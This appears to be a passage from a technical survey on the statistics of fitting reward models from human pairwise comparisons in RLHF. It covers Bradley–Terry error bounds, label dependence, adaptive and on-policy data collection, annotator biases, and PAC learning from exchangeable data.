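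On the frequentist reading, the state is a real but unknown feature of the population, such as the share of eligible annotators who would prefer A under the current instructions. The analyst needs no prior for it. The learner's estimate can still have a known error rate. If developers repeatedly collected datasets of this size from the realized state, the fitted gap would fall within a stated distance of that state's true gap in, say, 95% of them. A subjective judgment of symmetry is not enough to support this claim, which depends on how the developer collected the labels, and in particular on whether recruitment kept drawing from the same pool and the instructions stayed the same. An outsider can at least try to check those facts, which is an advantage over a prior that reflects only the analyst's beliefs.

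Pestov notes that exchangeability is central to a continuing argument between frequentists and Bayesians, but he sees no need to take sides because learning theory has its own aims. He seems right about predicting further labels from the same wave, since with enough data both camps will reach nearly the same number unless the prior excludes it. They differ when a developer wants to know what annotators would choose under the other instruction sheet, because even a million labels from the first sheet amount to a single draw from the mixing measure. The subjectivist can still give an answer, but it will rest almost entirely on opinions held before seeing the labels, while the frequentist has to collect labels under the other sheet.

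## What fitting a Bradley–Terry reward requires of the labels

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) bounds the error of the maximum-likelihood fit for linear rewards. When the labels come from one population state, this error measures how far the fitted reward is from that state's true reward. The proof uses independence in only one place, where it requires independent labels but not independent pairs.

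### The bound for a linear reward

Write $u_i = \phi(x_i,a_i) - \phi(x_i,b_i)$ for the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, so that the reward gap is $\eta^\top u_i$. Zhu and colleagues assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true parameter $\eta^\star$. The features are known and fixed, with length at most $L$, and the parameter has length at most $B$ and coordinates that sum to zero. The fitted parameter $\hat\eta$ minimizes the usual training loss within the same limits. Then for any $\lambda > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

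$$\|\hat\eta - \eta^\star\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n u_i u_i^\top,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is a universal constant.

The norm on the left has a simple meaning. For any vector $v$,

$$\|v\|_\Sigma^2 = v^\top \Sigma v = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (v^\top u_i)^2,$$

and when $v = \hat\eta - \eta^\star$, each $v^\top u_i$ is the error in one fitted reward gap. The bound therefore limits the root-mean-square error of the reward gaps over the pairs in the dataset. The term $\lambda I$ handles directions in feature space that no pair covers. If the pairs cover every direction, the analyst can set $\lambda = 0$.

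Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, and doubling the number of features requires about twice as many comparisons to keep the same bound. The constant $\gamma$ can matter more than either. It is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps, $\gamma = 1/(2 + e^{G} + e^{-G})$ if no gap exceeds $G$. (The lemma as printed takes $G = LB$, but its proof uses $2LB$, which is correct because a gap is the difference of two rewards that can each be as large as $LB$ in magnitude.) $\gamma$ is about 1/9.5 for $G = 2$ and 1/150 for $G = 5$, so the same guarantee requires about 250 times as many comparisons at $G = 5$. At a gap of 5, one response already wins 99.3% of the time, so the labels make it hard to distinguish that gap from a gap of 6.

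Linearity is a restriction because most developers train the whole network, not only its last layer. Zhu and colleagues also give a bound for nonlinear rewards, but it contains a term for the reward's curvature that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

### Where the proof uses independence

The training loss curves upward by at least $\gamma$ in every direction that the pairs cover. Since $\hat\eta$ minimizes the loss, it can lie far from $\eta^\star$ only if the loss has a steep slope at $\eta^\star$. That slope is

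$$\nabla L_n(\eta^\star) = -\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i u_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = Y_i - \sigma(\eta^{\star\top} u_i).$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the *label noise*, the difference between the label and its probability. If the first response wins with probability 0.7, the noise is 0.3 when it wins and −0.7 when it loses, which averages to zero. The squared size of the slope, in the norm that the proof needs, is

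$$\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_{j=1}^n M_{ij}\, \varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{n^2}\, u_i^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} u_j.$$

The weights $M_{ij}$ depend only on the pairs. If the labels are independent given the pairs, $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ has mean zero whenever $i \ne j$, so only the $n$ diagonal terms contribute to the expected value. Their expected sum is at most $d/(4n)$, because the diagonal weights sum to at most $d/n$ and a binary label has variance at most ¼. Zhu and colleagues then apply a concentration inequality for independent noise, which adds a term in $\log(1/\delta)/n$ and gives a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$.

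The result for the expected value requires only that the noise terms be uncorrelated given the pairs, which is weaker than independence. When the noise is correlated, the $n^2 - n$ off-diagonal terms also contribute. If annotators judge a single pair $n$ times and every two noise terms have correlation $\rho$, the double sum has expected value $v\,(1 + (n-1)\rho)/n$, where $v$ is the variance of a label. As $n$ grows, this tends to $v\rho$ rather than zero.

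Zhu and colleagues describe prompts as draws from a fixed distribution, but their lemma holds conditionally on the pairs and does not use that distribution. It therefore applies to any list of pairs that the developer draws up before labelling, which statisticians call a *fixed design*, and the pairs need not be i.i.d. or exchangeable.

What the developer learns still depends on the list of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues construct four responses with rewards −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The responses share features, so evidence about one affects the estimated rewards of the others. The developer compares the first response with the second $n-1$ times, and the second with the third only once. With probability 27%, the second response wins that single comparison even though it is worse. The fitted reward then ranks one of the two bad responses highest. Choosing that response loses at least 1 unit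 of reward, and no number of further comparisons between the first two corrects the mistake. The labels are independent, and the bound still holds because the single comparison has weight only $1/n$ in the mean squared error.

Their remedy is to score a policy by its lowest expected reward under any parameter within the error bound, which penalizes responses that the data cover poorly. In this example, the loss from doing so shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The distribution of the pairs does matter for how well a fitted reward predicts labels on new prompts.

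### Rankings split into pairs

Zhu and colleagues also analyse rankings of $K$ responses, whose pairwise labels depend on one another. They assume that separate rankings are independent and that each follows the Plackett–Luce model, in which the annotator picks a response as best with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then picks the best of those that remain in the same way, until all are ranked. One way to fit the reward is to maximize the probability of the whole rankings. InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into pairs and added up the Bradley–Terry losses, as if the pairs were independent.

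Splitting rankings into pairs works even though the pairs within a ranking are dependent. Zhu and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for it as for single comparisons, with $\Sigma$ now an average over all pairs in all rankings. Under Plackett–Luce, each pair taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry model, so every noise term still has mean zero, and the noise from different rankings is independent. However, $n$ in this bound is the number of rankings, so 10,000 rankings of nine responses give $n = 10{,}000$, even though they yield 360,000 pairs.

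They show that, for large $n$, fitting the whole ranking gives a smaller variance than splitting it. Their bound for the whole-ranking fit is worse by a factor of $K^2$, but they attribute this factor to a loose analysis.

When all $K$ responses are equally good, every order is equally likely, so a given response is equally likely to have any number of pairwise wins from 0 to $K-1$. The variance of that number is $(K^2-1)/12$, whereas independent labels would give $(K-1)/4$. The variance of a fitted reward gap is therefore $(K+1)/3$ times the value given by the formula for independent pairs. For nine responses this ratio is 10/3, so the reported standard error is too small by a factor of 1.8. Splitting rankings into pairs reduces efficiency much less, requiring only about 14% more rankings than the whole-ranking fit for the same precision. A developer can reasonably keep the simpler pairwise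 loss, provided the standard errors are computed from the variation between rankings.

### Pairs chosen in the light of earlier labels

Many algorithms use the labels collected so far to choose the next pair. The proof above then fails, even if choosing pairs this way doesn't affect how people answer. The weights $M_{ij}$ depend on all the pairs, so if the first label affected the choice of the tenth pair, the weights carry information about $\varepsilon_1$. The off-diagonal terms then need not average to zero.

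The likelihood is unaffected, because the rule for picking pairs doesn't involve the unknown reward and so drops out of the maximization. What the labels must satisfy is

$$E[\,Y_t \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_{t-1}, X_t\,] = \sigma(\Delta_{r^\star}(X_t)),$$

where $r^\star$ is the true reward. Given everything that has happened and the pair now on the screen, the label has its Bradley–Terry probability. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, state the corresponding assumption: the outcome is conditionally independent of the history, given the chosen pair and the context. Independence given *all* the pairs would be too much to ask, because later pairs do reveal something about a label if the algorithm reacted to it.

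Under this condition, each noise term has mean zero given its past, so the running sum $S_t = \varepsilon_1 u_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t u_t$ is a *martingale*, the standard model of winnings in a fair game. A gambler in such a game can choose each stake after seeing all earlier results, but the expected gain from the next bet is still zero. Here the algorithm chooses the stake $u_t$, and the label determines the outcome of the bet.

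*Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) turns this into an error bound. (In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses an option and observes the result of that option only.) Scale the features so that each $u_t$ has length at most 1, and fix a direction $\xi$ of length at most 1. Since $e^z \le 1 + z + z^2$ for $z \le 1$, and the noise has conditional mean zero,

$$E\big[e^{\varepsilon_t \xi^\top u_t} \mid \text{past}, X_t\big] \le 1 + v_t (\xi^\top u_t)^2 \le e^{v_t (\xi^\top u_t)^2},$$

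where $v_t$ is the variance of the label given the past and the pair. It follows that the process

$$\exp\Big(\xi^\top S_t - \sum_{i=1}^t v_i (\xi^\top u_i)^2\Big)$$

starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not rise on average. Ville's inequality states that such a process has probability at most $\delta$ of *ever* reaching $1/\delta$. Averaging the process over many directions $\xi$ then limits the length of $S_t$, relative to the information in the pairs that the algorithm actually chose. *Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks for a Conversion Model* (2022) credits Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues with bringing this averaging argument to linear bandits, and *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) is an early source for it.

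The extra freedom worsens the rate only slightly, since Zhu and colleagues note that their bound for fixed pairs improves on the bandit version only in logarithmic factors. The developer doesn't need a new estimator either. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) builds its confidence set around the maximum-likelihood fit with a limit on the parameter's length, the kind of fit Zhu and colleagues analyse. The set contains every parameter whose loss is within a threshold of the minimum. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) extends confidence bounds of this kind to logistic models with infinitely many features.

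### Comparing again only after a win

An estimate can be biased even when its error bound is valid. Suppose two responses are equally good, so each label is a fair coin toss. An algorithm has annotators compare them once, then again only if the first response wins.

| Labels | Probability | Share of wins | Sum of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Win, then loss | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
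| Win, then win | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |

The expected share of wins is $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1 = 0.375$, although every label had probability 0.5. A first loss leaves the share at 0% because no further comparison is made, while a first win leads to a second comparison that may lower the share from 100%. The noise still sums to zero on average, as the martingale property requires. The bias comes from dividing by the number of comparisons, which depends on the labels.

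The size of the bias depends on how the developer combines such pairs. Across a thousand of them, the algorithm would collect about 1,500 labels with 750 wins, so the pooled share of wins is one half. Averaging the thousand separate shares instead gives 0.375. A reward model that uses the same parameters for many pairs pools the labels in roughly the first way, whereas a table with a separate win rate for each pair has the full bias.

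The martingale bound is *time-uniform*, meaning that it covers all sample sizes at once. *Dynamic pricing and assortment under a contextual MNL demand* (2021), which studies a related model of customers' choices, writes the guarantee as

$$P(\eta^\star \in C_t \ \text{for all } t) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

with $C_t$ the confidence set after $t$ observations. This repairs the damage from looking at the data repeatedly. If a developer computes an ordinary 95% interval for a fair label after each comparison and stops as soon as it excludes 0.5, the interval will exclude 0.5 sooner or later with certainty. A time-uniform 95% interval excludes 0.5 at any point in the whole run with probability at most 5%, whatever rule decides when to stop.

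It does not move the centre of the interval, so the expected share in the example remains 0.375, and the interval stays valid only because it is very wide after one or two labels. It also cannot supply information that the algorithm did not collect. If the algorithm drops a pair after one loss, and no other pair involves the same features, the interval for that pair's reward gap never narrows.

### Active learning

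Some methods for choosing informative pairs don't use the labels, so the simpler proof covers them. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair whose feature difference $u$ is least covered by the earlier pairs, meaning the one with the largest $\|u\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$. Since $\Sigma$ depends only on features, the developer could choose every pair before anyone labels one.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, also choose the pairs in advance. They generate many responses to each prompt, which is cheap, and spend the labelling budget on a well-chosen subset of the possible pairs. Their upper and lower bounds on the final model's shortfall match, and both depend on the choice of pairs through a single information matrix similar to $\Sigma$. They note that developers often assemble comparisons in batches before annotation anyway, because coordinating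 annotators is expensive.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, do use the labels to choose pairs. They want to learn which response is better in every pair. If the confidence interval for a reward gap lies entirely above zero, they see no reason to collect more labels for that pair, however wide the interval is. They prefer pairs whose interval still contains zero and would have to shrink most to exclude it. In one constructed case, $d$ pairs have unrelated parameters, and one pair has a gap of $\epsilon$ while the rest have gaps of 1. A rule that reduces uncertainty everywhere needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 against 200, up to constants and logarithms.

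The confidence interval they use is valid only for a fixed design. In one of their algorithms, the labels influence which pairs are chosen, so the algorithm ends by sending all the pairs from its main rounds to annotators again and fits the final reward to the new labels alone. The new labels had no influence on the choice of pairs, so the fixed-design proof applies.

Zhao and Jun suggest that the bounds of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues would also require labelling twice. This seems mistaken, because the martingale argument is designed to permit adaptive choice. A better reason to label twice is that, for any single reward gap, the martingale interval is wider by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$. Narrowing an interval by that factor takes $d$ times as many labels, whereas relabelling at most doubles the number used in the main rounds.

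However, this advantage appears only in very large datasets. The fixed-design interval holds only if no pair is too influential. With the published constants, even a perfectly balanced list must contain about $459\,d^2$ labels for $d$ features, which is 46,000 labels for ten features and 4.6 million for a hundred. Their simpler greedy algorithm skips the second round and applies the same interval to adaptively collected labels, but they note that the interval has no guarantee in that case.

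Waiting for each label before choosing the next pair would also be slow. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves guarantees under the Bradley–Terry model for an algorithm that updates only occasionally, so many annotators can work in parallel between updates.

### Comparisons on the latest model's outputs

Developers usually collect comparisons adaptively, even when they don't set out to do active learning. Lambert explains that practitioners believe preference data work best when they are *on-policy*, meaning that the responses come from the current family of models. Vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a typical contract, and Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. The developer trains on one batch, and the new model writes the responses for the next. If early annotators preferred long answers, later pairs will contain longer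 answers. The pairs are then neither independent nor exchangeable, but the condition on the labels can still hold, provided that annotators judge a given pair the same way regardless of which model wrote it or when they see it.

Recent theory helps explain why on-policy data work well. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If all responses come from one fixed reference model, the error after $n$ comparisons shrinks only like $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ measures how poorly that model covers good responses. With on-policy data, a first batch of about $C$ comparisons is enough to improve the model, and the improved model's responses make the next batch more informative. Repeating this gives much faster convergence.

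*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a developer who pairs each response from the current best model with one from the reference model. The total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only like $\log T$, apart from a factor for the complexity of the reward class, and the algorithm needs no deliberate exploration.

Lu and colleagues show what such results require of the prompts. Their algorithm ranks several language models while choosing which ones to compare. In the opening stage, it picks a random pair with probability $t^{-\alpha}$ at step $t$, and otherwise includes the model that currently looks best for the prompt. The error in this stage shrinks like $t^{\alpha - 1/2}$. With $\alpha = ¼$, halving it takes sixteen times as many steps, compared with four under purely random choice. Later the algorithm always includes the model that looks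 best, yet the error shrinks at the usual rate of $t^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms. This rate relies on the assumption that the prompts are i.i.d. and so varied that every model is the best choice for a fair share of them, which keeps every model in the comparisons without random selection. The proof therefore uses the i.i.d. assumption to ensure coverage and the martingale condition to handle the label noise.

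Once several batches exist, the developer has to decide whether to pool them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling and training with small open models and 1,000 instructions per round. Reward models trained on all rounds together led to much better policies than those trained on the latest round or on a fixed-size sample from every round, though gains diminished after the third round for most methods. The benefit of pooling fits the theory, since the martingale bound applies to the pooled loss. But a single fixed 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled every round, so all the labels reflected the same preferences. Human annotators' preferences may differ between rounds if they receive revised instructions.

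### The reward of the realized state

The bound still holds even though the unknown instruction sheets of the previous section make the labels dependent. Suppose that within each latent population state $Q$ the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model with parameter $\eta_Q$. Given $Q$, the labels have independent noise around $\sigma(\eta_Q^\top u_i)$, so the fitted parameter lies within the stated distance of $\eta_Q$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Since this guarantee holds for every state, it also holds on average over the mixing measure, which need not be known. The same reasoning covers adaptively chosen pairs if the state stays the same throughout the collection.

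The condition fails if the target is the preference averaged over states. In the example with the two instruction sheets, once A has won seven of the first ten comparisons, the noise in later labels, measured from the average of 0.55, has a mean of 0.11. More labels don't average this out; they narrow the interval around the reward gap for the realized state.

The bound also assumes that each state has a single reward. If a state includes people with different rewards, their pooled choices generally do not follow a Bradley–Terry model, and the fitted reward is a compromise between theirs.

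### Fatigue, order effects and visible votes

Some influences on annotators, such as fatigue, violate the condition itself even when all labels are independent. Suppose a response's true reward is 1 higher than its rival's, so a rested annotator prefers it 73% of the time, but annotators click at random in the second half of each session. The response is then preferred in 61.6% of all comparisons, and the fitted gap converges to 0.47. Collecting more sessions makes the developer more confident in this wrong value.

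Order effects are easier to deal with if the developer recorded the order. Suppose two responses differ by 1 in reward, and whichever appears on the left gets a bonus of 0.5. If the better response always appears on the left, the fitted gap is 1.5. Randomizing the sides removes most of the error, but the gap still converges to 0.94, because averaging the two probabilities and then taking log-odds pulls the result toward zero. Adding the side to the model as a feature removes the bias completely if the bonus is constant, because the label then has the mean the model specifies, given everything in the record.

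Carry-over from one comparison to the next is harder to handle. If an annotator judges a pair more harshly after reading an excellent answer in the previous one, the label depends on that earlier comparison, and the developer would have to model the dependence correctly. An annotator's lasting taste creates a similar problem, because their earlier labels help predict their later ones.

Labels can mislead the developer most when annotators see one another's answers. Suppose A and B are equally good, and people who judge alone choose each half the time. But the interface shows a running tally that starts at one vote each, and every annotator picks A with probability equal to A's current share of the votes. If the first annotator picks A, the next picks A with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. This is the Pólya urn, a classical model in which the vote share converges to a random limit, uniformly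 distributed between 0 and 1. With probability 60%, the limit is above 0.7 or below 0.3, so the fitted reward gap ends up larger than about 0.85 in favor of A or B, even though the true gap is zero.

The probability of a sequence of labels depends only on how many votes each response received, so the labels are exchangeable, and they are i.i.d. given the limiting share. The error bound also holds for the reward of this "state", but the state depends on how the first few votes happened to fall, and a second group of the same kind of people could settle on the opposite preference. As with the instruction sheets, the developer cannot detect the problem from one file of labels. The developer has to know what the interface displayed, or collect labels from several groups that cannot see each other's votes.

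## Generalization to new comparisons from the same population

Developers seldom inspect a reward model's parameters. They want the model to predict labels outside its training data, and learning theory has guarantees for this that don't depend on recovering the true parameters. Write $\ell_r(Z)$ for the training loss of a reward function $r$ on a single comparison $Z$, and suppose for now that the comparisons are i.i.d. from a distribution $Q$. The quantity to control is

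$$\Gamma_n = \sup_r \left| \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ell_r(Z_i) - E_Q[\ell_r(Z)] \right|,$$

the largest difference, over all reward functions the developer might fit, between the average loss on the data and the expected loss on a new comparison. The bound has to cover the whole class because the developer chooses $r$ after seeing the labels. If $\Gamma_n$ is below $\epsilon$, the reward function with the lowest training loss has an expected loss within $2\epsilon$ of the best in the class.

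A typical guarantee in *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning gives a number $s(\delta, \epsilon)$, the *sample complexity*, such that $P(\Gamma_n \ge \epsilon) \le \delta$ whenever $n \ge s(\delta, \epsilon)$, whatever $Q$ is. For a class of yes-or-no predictors, such a number exists exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

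When the comparisons are only exchangeable, "the expected loss on a new comparison" is ambiguous. In the example with two instruction sheets, suppose A has won seven of the first ten comparisons. The probability that the next annotator prefers A is 0.7 or 0.4 given the sheet in use, 0.66 given only the ten labels, and 0.55 averaged over the two sheets without using the labels. Whether exchangeable data permit learning depends on which of these probabilities the learner is meant to estimate.

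### Copies of one comparison

Pestov uses a sequence of identical copies to show that ordinary learning can fail on exchangeable data. Suppose a developer draws one comparison at random from a source with 100 equally likely pairs of responses and records it 10,000 times. The file is exchangeable, but it contains a label for only one pair. Two reward functions that agree on that pair and disagree on the other 99 have the same training loss, and adding more copies will not change that. Pestov concludes that no class with at least two functions is PAC learnable from exchangeable data in general.

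The same sequence is trivial to predict after one record, because every later comparison is a copy of the first, but the reward on the other 99 pairs remains unknown. Pestov therefore proposes the weaker goal of predicting the rest of the sequence that produced the data.

### The uniform law and its predictive form

His proposal builds on Berti and Rigo's *A Glivenko-Cantelli theorem for exchangeable random variables* (1997). The classical Glivenko–Cantelli theorem compares, for each threshold $t$, the share of i.i.d. numbers at or below $t$ with the probability that one of them falls there. The largest difference over all $t$ tends to zero as the number of observations grows. As Pestov reports, Berti and Rigo proved that an exchangeable sequence has this property if and only if it is i.i.d.

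This follows from de Finetti's theorem. Observed shares converge to the probabilities in the realized state $Q$ (0.7 or 0.4 in the example), but before any data arrive, a single observation has the average distribution $\bar Q = \int Q\,\mu(dQ)$. $Q$ and $\bar Q$ are equal with certainty only if the mixing measure $\mu$ puts all its weight on one state.

The theorem survives if one replaces $\bar Q$ with the distribution of the next observation given the data so far. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo (2018), in *Asymptotic predictive inference with exchangeable data*, give a short proof that covers much more than thresholds. Let $\hat Q_n$ be the observed distribution of the first $n$ records and $\bar Q_n$ the distribution of the next record given those $n$. Let $\|P - P'\|$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P'$ assign to any event in some chosen class. The predictive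 distribution is the average of $Q$ over what the analyst still considers possible, so $\bar Q_n(B) = E[Q(B) \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n]$ for every event $B$. An average of differences is never larger in size than the average of their sizes, and therefore

$$\|\hat Q_n - \bar Q_n\| \le E\big[\,\|\hat Q_n - Q\| \;\big|\; Z_1, \dots, Z_n\big].$$

Given $Q$, the records are i.i.d., so $\|\hat Q_n - Q\|$ tends to zero in every state by the ordinary theorem. The right side then also tends to zero by a convergence theorem for conditional expectations.

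For classes of events with finite VC dimension, the same paper shows that the difference is eventually no larger than about $\sqrt{\log\log n/(2n)}$. In the two-sheet example, the difference is of roughly this order. After a few hundred labels under the first sheet, the predicted probability is almost exactly 0.7, while the observed share still varies around 0.7 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.21/n}$. Other mixtures give smaller differences. With the running tally of votes described earlier, A's chance of the next vote is $(m+1)/(n+2)$ after $m$ votes out of $n$, which is within $1/(n+2)$ of the observed share. *Asymptotics of Predictive Distributions* (Berti, Pratelli and Rigo, 2017) reports that for binary data the difference shrinks at this faster $1/n$ rate whenever the mixing measure has a sufficiently smooth density.

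These results hold with probability one under the analyst's own mixture. A stricter standard, common in Bayesian statistics, requires predictions to converge under every possible state, including those the mixture excludes. The analyst who predicted 0.40 after A had won 550 of 1,000 comparisons fails this standard. Berti and colleagues (2018) defend the weaker standard as closer to de Finetti's view that probabilities should concern observable facts. Their defence helps an analyst who trusts the mixture, but a developer who has no idea what the mixing measure looks like needs a guarantee that does not depend on it.

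### Learning from a mixture of states

Pestov turned the predictive law into a theorem about learning. Suppose a class of functions satisfies the uniform law for i.i.d. data with sample complexity $s(\delta,\epsilon)$. Then, under a mild technical condition, there is one learning rule whose expected error on the next observation, given the data, is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every exchangeable sequence. The sample complexity rises from $s(\delta,\epsilon)$ to $s(\delta\epsilon, \epsilon/2)$.

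The cost comes from converting an error in the realized state into an error given the data. Let $e$ be the error of the fitted function in the realized state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With enough data, the i.i.d. theorem makes $e$ at most $\epsilon/2$ except with some small probability $\delta'$. The expected error given the data then satisfies

$$E[e \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n] \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + P\big(e > \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n\big).$$

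The last term has an average of at most $\delta'$ over datasets. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds $\epsilon/2$ in at most a fraction $2\delta'/\epsilon$ of them, so $\delta'$ must be about $\delta\epsilon$ to keep the total failure probability below $\delta$. (This version of the argument needs $\delta\epsilon/2$, a difference that hardly matters because the sample size depends on $\delta'$ only through its logarithm.)

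Halving $\epsilon$ has a larger effect on the number of comparisons needed. Human labels are noisy, and bounds for noisy labels usually grow like $1/\epsilon^2$, so the number would roughly quadruple. Pestov works out the noiseless case, in which the learner sees exact values of an unknown yes-or-no function. For a VC dimension of 100, an error of 10% and a confidence of 95%, his bounds require about 62,000 observations if the data are i.i.d. and about 140,000 if they are exchangeable.

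Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, remove the cost by choosing a different target. They measure error by the expected loss in the realized state, which for an exchangeable sequence is the long-run average loss over all its future comparisons. In the formula for $\Gamma_n$, $Q$ is now the realized state, which is random and unknown. Their theorem is that any sample size that suffices for every i.i.d. distribution also suffices for every mixture of them. The proof takes three lines:

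$$\begin{aligned} P(\Gamma_n \ge \epsilon) &= E\big[P(\Gamma_n \ge \epsilon \mid Q)\big] \\ &= E\big[P_Q(\Gamma_n \ge \epsilon)\big] \\ &\le E[\delta] = \delta, \end{aligned}$$

where $P_Q$ is the probability when the comparisons are i.i.d. from a fixed $Q$.

The first line writes the overall probability of failure as the average, over the mixing measure, of the probability of failure in each state. It holds for any random variable $Q$ and requires no assumptions about the data.

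The second line uses de Finetti's theorem. Once we fix the state, the comparisons are independent draws from $Q$, and $\Gamma_n$ compares their average loss with the expected loss under $Q$. The conditional probability therefore equals the failure probability of an ordinary i.i.d. problem.

The third line applies the i.i.d. theorem to each of these problems. Since $n$ is at least $s(\delta,\epsilon)$, which is a sufficient sample size for every distribution, each failure probability is at most $\delta$, and so is their average. This bound doesn't depend on the mixing measure, so the developer doesn't need to know or estimate it.

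The proof fails when the target is the loss averaged over states. The first line still holds, but the second no longer leads to an i.i.d. problem that the theorem covers, because the data come from $Q$ and the centre from $\bar Q$. In the state where A wins 70% of the time, the probability that the observed share differs from 0.55 by more than 0.1 tends to one as the number of comparisons grows, so the bound of $\delta$ used in the third line fails.

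Pestov's target avoids this failure, but it includes the learner's remaining uncertainty about the state. After seven wins in ten, the prediction of 0.66 still gives some weight to the second sheet, and it approaches 0.7 only as further labels make that sheet implausible. If A wins 70 of the first 100, the prediction is within a few billionths of 0.7. Shalizi and Kontorovich write that their learner doesn't have to use data to narrow down the posterior distribution over states.

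Pestov had asked whether one could keep the original sample complexity, and they answer that one can with the right target. But his question concerned a different target, the next observation given the data. They object that his target keeps changing as data arrive. That is a serious problem for a process such as a Markov chain, whose next step may always depend on the last one. For exchangeable comparisons the target converges, and the two kinds of error become almost identical in large datasets. The increase in sample complexity also depends on how one states the guarantee. If one bounds the average size of the difference over datasets rather than its probability of exceeding $\epsilon$, the i.i.d. bound carries over unchanged by the inequality of Berti and colleagues.

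### A deep-network guarantee under a shared state

Few theorems about reward models mention exchangeability, but the argument above extends many of them to exchangeable data. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of a reward represented by a deep network, without assuming linearity. The paper assumes that prompts come from one distribution, pairs of responses come from a fixed finite set, and labels follow the Bradley–Terry model or one of several related models.

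Their proof begins with a single fixed reward function. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded terms strays from its expected value, the average loss over $n$ comparisons lies within

$$\kappa_0 \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the expected loss with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\kappa_0$ bounds the loss on any one comparison. The next step extends this to all networks of a given size. Luo and colleagues choose a finite list of representative networks such that every other network gives nearly the same rewards as one on the list. They apply Hoeffding's inequality to each representative and add up the failure probabilities. The length of the list enters only through its logarithm, so the list can be enormous.

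Independence between comparisons is needed only for Hoeffding's inequality. The bound on $\Gamma_n$ depends on the size of the network and on $\kappa_0$, but not on the distribution of the comparisons. It therefore satisfies the condition of the mixture theorem and holds for the realized state with the same $n$ and $\delta$. As long as losses stay bounded, it holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false in that state. Shalizi and Kontorovich leave open whether their theory extends to real-valued functions, but the three-line proof does not use the functions' values, so it applies to this loss.

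To get from the loss to the reward itself, Luo and colleagues need further assumptions. Up to constants, they show that the average squared error of the fitted reward is at most

$$\frac{\kappa_0}{\kappa_2\,\kappa_\Lambda}\left( c\,(\log n)^2\, n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} \right),$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the input, $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the true reward, $\kappa_2$ is the smallest curvature of the loss, and $c$ depends on $d$, $\beta$ and the number of responses. The coverage constant $\kappa_\Lambda$ plays the role of connectivity in the work of Pukdee and colleagues. To compute it, one draws a graph with the responses as nodes, weights each edge by the fraction of comparisons between its two ends, and takes a lower bound on the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. This eigenvalue is near zero when the comparisons hardly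 connect one group of responses to the rest.

Under exchangeability, each of these constants can vary with the state. For example, a project might compare short, long and tabular responses. If it compares all pairs of styles equally often, the eigenvalue is 1. In another state, tabular responses might appear in only one comparison in 10,000, half the time against each of the other styles. The eigenvalue would then fall to 0.00015, and the bound on the squared error would be about 6,700 times larger. The developer would learn almost nothing about tabular responses, despite learning a great deal about short and long ones.

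A guarantee with fixed constants therefore requires those constants to be valid in nearly every state. If they fail in states with total probability $\eta$, the overall probability of failure is at most $\delta + \eta$. A developer who wants 95% confidence can't get it from a theorem whose coverage condition fails with probability 10%, however small $\delta$ is. Coverage is easy to check once the data have been collected, since it depends only on how often each pair of responses appears in the dataset.

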